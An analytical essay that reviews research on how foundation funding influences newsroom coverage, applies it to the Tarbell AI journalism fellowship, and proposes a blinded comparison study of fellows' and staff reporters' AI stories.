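In the survey, 57 percent of funders, including three-quarters of private foundations, had paid for journalism on subjects where they were also trying to change policy or public behaviour. Thirty-six percent of nonprofit newsrooms had received an offer to fund a specific investigation or series, and 69 percent of those accepted, so about a quarter of all the nonprofits had taken such money. Most of them said they already had the project on their list. That may well be true, but editors usually have far more ideas than reporters to pursue them, and a donor's offer can determine which idea gets done.

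Some newsrooms said a relationship with a funder had affected their coverage even without an offer or any discussion of it. In the survey, 19 percent of the nonprofits and 10 percent of the commercial newsrooms said they had increased coverage of something a funder cared about.

Donors can also change how reporters spend their time. All but one of the journalists in Ferrucci and Nelson mentioned grants tied to new technology, such as virtual reality. Some described having to consult the public on stories where they saw no sense in it, or travelling to conferences to publicise the foundation's work. The researchers compared foundations to advertisers, but without the firewall that newsrooms built against advertisers. *Foundation grants have strings attached* (2020), from Nieman Lab, Harvard's site on the news business, accepted that grants come with conditions but said the comparison went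 "a bit" too far. The objection is reasonable, since an order to use virtual reality wastes a reporter's time but doesn't shield anyone from scrutiny. Such an order would matter more if the donor sold the technology, as OpenAI does when it pays newsrooms to build AI tools.

Grant records show what donors want covered, but not what newsrooms publish. *Philanthropy-supported journalism in Europe* (2025), which covers donations to media in Britain and Spain from 2009 to 2024, found that American foundations were clearly the dominant funders of journalism projects there. A theme that appeals to a few foundations in New York or San Francisco can therefore attract money in several countries.

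### Choice of reporter

None of this research examines an intermediary that selects reporters and places them in other organizations' newsrooms. The nearest evidence is about which journalists do well when foundations provide the funding. Scott and colleagues found that large, established outlets had an advantage because they could afford staff to write applications and reports, and that journalists who disliked fundraising were more likely to leave the field. The editor of Humanosphere, a site about global health and poverty, said it closed in 2017 partly because he was unsuited to sales.

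In the NORC survey, 78 percent of funders considered the diversity of a newsroom's staff, board and leadership before making a grant. Funders could consider people's beliefs in the same way, but the survey didn't cover that. Whether Tarbell's selection favours people worried about AI therefore remains an open question that the research on other foundations can't settle.

### Caution towards funders

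Only 1 percent of the nonprofit newsrooms in the NORC survey, or about three, admitted they had avoided a subject because a story might conflict with a funder's other activities. Among commercial newsrooms, the figure was 4 percent.

Extra coverage isn't necessarily 19 times as common as avoidance. An editor can easily remember publishing more about schools after an education grant and needn't be ashamed of it. She may not realise that she has avoided a story, and avoidance is more embarrassing to admit.

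Foundation employees in Ferrucci and Nelson's study worried that newsrooms were less willing to tell them about failed experiments than successful ones, for fear of losing the next grant. This suggests that grantees do keep quiet about some things. The worry was about reports to the foundation, not news stories, but the same editor often handles both, and the incentive is similar.

Newsrooms sometimes cover their own funders. Forty-five percent of the nonprofit newsrooms had covered a funder or partner, and 71 percent of those disclosed the relationship in every such story. Twenty-eight percent of commercial newsrooms had done so, but only 44 percent of those said they had disclosed the relationship. NBC's original omission was therefore fairly ordinary for a commercial newsroom, though that doesn't excuse it.

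### Studies that compare published stories

Lincoln (2025), in *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model*, reviewed the academic literature and found very little on how donations affect news content. She suggested comparing coverage of the same subject by foundation-funded and commercial outlets, or following newsrooms over time. Scott and colleagues had noticed the same gap six years earlier. No comprehensive analysis of stories then existed to support some researchers' claim that foundation money diverts reporters from deep structural problems.

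Researchers have compared the stories that nonprofit and other newsrooms publish. These studies can show a difference, but donor money may not be the cause, because a nonprofit may also have a different audience, staff and purpose.

Research on owners offers a better model. *Does Local News Stay Local?* (Wanner, Hager and Field, 2025) examined how coverage changed at local American television stations after the broadcasting company Sinclair bought them. It used software to sort the stations' YouTube videos by subject and compare their vocabulary before and after the purchase. Under Sinclair, the stations covered more national news and more polarising national issues, at the expense of local subjects. An owner has far more power over a station than Tarbell has over The Guardian, so we can infer little about AI fellows from the size of the change. The method is still useful because it relies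 on what the stations broadcast rather than on anyone's admission of influence.

### Does disclosure change readers' trust?

Apparently, no published experiment has shown readers the same story with and without a note about its funder. The closest survey evidence is about types of funding in general. Ha (2024), cited by Lincoln, found that American adults considered foundation-funded journalism much more trustworthy than advertising-funded journalism. Respondents might answer differently about a foundation that campaigns on the subject of the story.

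Researchers have tested other kinds of disclosure, especially about newsrooms' own use of AI. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), participants read news with a detailed note about AI use, a one-line note or no note. The detailed note lowered trust scores and made people less likely to subscribe. The one-line note produced results similar to no note. On average, participants checked sources least when they saw no note.

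Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* describes a trial in which ten newsrooms disclosed AI use in notes on real stories and invited readers to take a survey. Forty-two percent of respondents said the note made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 percent said it made them more likely to. Respondents chose to take part and saw no comparison story without a note, so these figures don't measure the disclosure's effect on trust.

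Explaining the reporting itself may have a better effect. Researchers tested articles from USA Today and The Tennessean with a box explaining how journalists had produced the story. According to Nieman Lab, this box improved readers' opinion of the news organisation more than a box that pointed them to an article with the opposite view. The effect didn't depend on readers' politics or on how much they already trusted online news.

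A funding note, like the AI notes, might make readers suspicious of something they would otherwise have ignored. Or it might reassure them, particularly if it identifies who edited the story and who had no part in it. A useful experiment would compare readers' reactions to the same story with no note, a note that mentions only Tarbell, and a note that also names Coefficient Giving and its interest in AI.

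Many readers would miss the funding note anyway. These notes usually go at the bottom of an article. When the newspaper chain McClatchy tested a box titled "Behind Our Reporting", 33.7 percent of those surveyed remembered it if it was inside the article and 21.2 percent if it was at the bottom, Nieman Lab reported. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but about two-thirds didn't remember the box even when it was inside the article.

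A disclosure can work even if it lowers a reader's trust score. For example, it has worked if she learns that a company's investor paid the reporter and then checks the claims more carefully.

### What individual AI stories can show

The public debate over Tarbell has relied on a handful of stories. The table classifies seven that Tarbell, its critics or its grantees have publicized.

| Story | Subject | Company under scrutiny | Was the funding disclosed? |
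|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Subpoenas to nonprofits | OpenAI | Only after a complaint |
| South China Morning Post | More efficient research with AI | None | Not reported |
| South China Morning Post | Flattery by AI models and mental health | None in particular | Not reported |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico | Sales of AI weapons in Britain | Anduril | Not reported |
| MIT Technology Review | AI's energy use | The industry in general | Not reported |
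| Le Monde | How researchers test AI models for safety | None | Not reported |
| Jasmine Sun's August 2026 article | Data centres | None in particular | Yes |

Two of the seven stories each scrutinise a single company, and neither company is Anthropic. Only Le Monde's article is mainly about AI safety research, while two concern energy or data centres. The subjects of these stories don't show what caused anyone to write them. The sample also isn't random, because Tarbell mentions work it is proud of and critics mention work they can use against it. A random sample from Tarbell's full list of supported stories would be much better, though it still couldn't show what the same newsrooms would have published without the money.

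Critics and defenders both read too much into single examples. Suppose an unbiased newsroom has a 90 percent chance of publishing a critical story about OpenAI in a given month, and a newsroom biased against the company has a 95 percent chance. Seeing one such story should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of bias only slightly, from 50 percent to about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI is so large and so often in the news that almost any competent newsroom will sometimes criticise it.

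A critical story about Anthropic is a little more informative. If an unbiased newsroom had a 60 percent chance of publishing one and a newsroom that favoured Anthropic had a 40 percent chance, the story would lower the probability of favouritism from 50 to 40 percent. Favouritism would still be possible, because a newsroom that favours Anthropic can publish one critical article and pass over four others.

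What counts as evidence of bias also depends on which bias the critic suspects. A donor protecting an investment in Anthropic would prefer fewer damaging stories about the company. A donor worried about catastrophe might welcome them, since Anthropic builds the systems that donor fears. The fellows' scoops about OpenAI and Anthropic that Tani mentioned are therefore some evidence against commercial favouritism, but they are consistent with a preference for stories about danger.

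### A better test

A researcher could start by comparing all the AI stories a fellow wrote during a nine-month placement with all those by staff reporters at the same newsroom in the same months. Staying within one newsroom removes differences in house style and audience. Using the same months accounts for events such as Jacob Coxon's resignation, which can keep every reporter busy covering AI risk.

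An assistant would remove the bylines, funding notes and newsroom's name, then shuffle the stories. Two coders who didn't know the purpose of the study would read each one separately and record:

- its main subject, such as severe future risks, present harms, business, policy or new products
- which companies it criticises or praises, and how strongly
- who the quoted sources are and where they work
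- whether it includes a proper answer from anyone it criticises

Another researcher could then check the sources against donors' grant records. The two coders' judgements would count only if they agreed far more often than by chance. At the end, the coders should guess which stories came from fellows. If they guessed well, the blinding would have failed and their judgements of tone would be suspect.

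The number of reporters limits what the test could detect. Suppose 15 fellows and 15 staff reporters each publish 36 stories, and severe risks are the main subject of 30 percent of the fellows' stories and 20 percent of the staff's. Stories by the same reporter resemble each other, so they aren't independent. If all 540 stories in each group were independent, the ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about five points. If a tenth of the variation in subject comes from differences between reporters, the margin is about 11 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Three years of fellows and as many staff reporters would reduce the margin to about six points.

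A difference between the fellow's stories and a staff reporter's might also reflect how an editor assigns them. If she gives safety stories to the fellow because he has studied the subject, the staff reporter will write fewer of them, widening the gap between the two even if the newsroom's total hasn't changed. The study should measure the newsroom's entire AI coverage before and during the placement, as Wanner and colleagues did with television stations, and do the same for similar newsrooms without a fellow. If the share of AI stories covering severe risks rose from 10 to 16 percent at the host newsrooms and from 10 to 14 percent at the others, the placements would account for about two points of the increase and the news for the other four, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

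Coders could test for slant by comparing how fellows and staff reporters cover the same event, such as OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. Using the same event matters because a story about a safety failure will sound more critical than one about a product launch, whoever writes it. If both groups cover the event but the fellows regularly leave out the company's best answer, that would be evidence of slanted reporting and not just a different choice of subject.

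Fellows who stay at their host newsrooms offer another way to test whether the source of a reporter's salary affects what she covers. Some move onto the newsroom's payroll, while others can stay for an additional year on the Tarbell Center's money. If a reporter changes subjects after the newsroom takes over her salary, and fellows still paid by Tarbell don't, the change in funding becomes a more plausible explanation. If her subjects stay the same, any difference between her coverage and her colleagues' probably comes from whom Tarbell chose or the training she received. Too few fellows have followed either path for a firm result yet.

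To study rejected stories, the researchers would need host newsrooms to provide a confidential record of each idea that fellows and staff proposed, who proposed it and what the editor decided. They could then see whether editors rejected ideas about Coefficient Giving or Jaan Tallinn more often than ideas about comparable donors with no link to the newsroom. Fellows might never propose such stories, so the researchers should also ask them privately about ideas they had kept to themselves.

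The researchers should publish their categories and predictions before they see any results, and neither Tarbell's donors nor AI companies should pay for the work. Tarbell could further strengthen the test with its new newsroom fund. If more newsrooms deserve grants than the fund can support in one round, Tarbell could choose among them by lottery and let the researchers follow both the winners and the losers.
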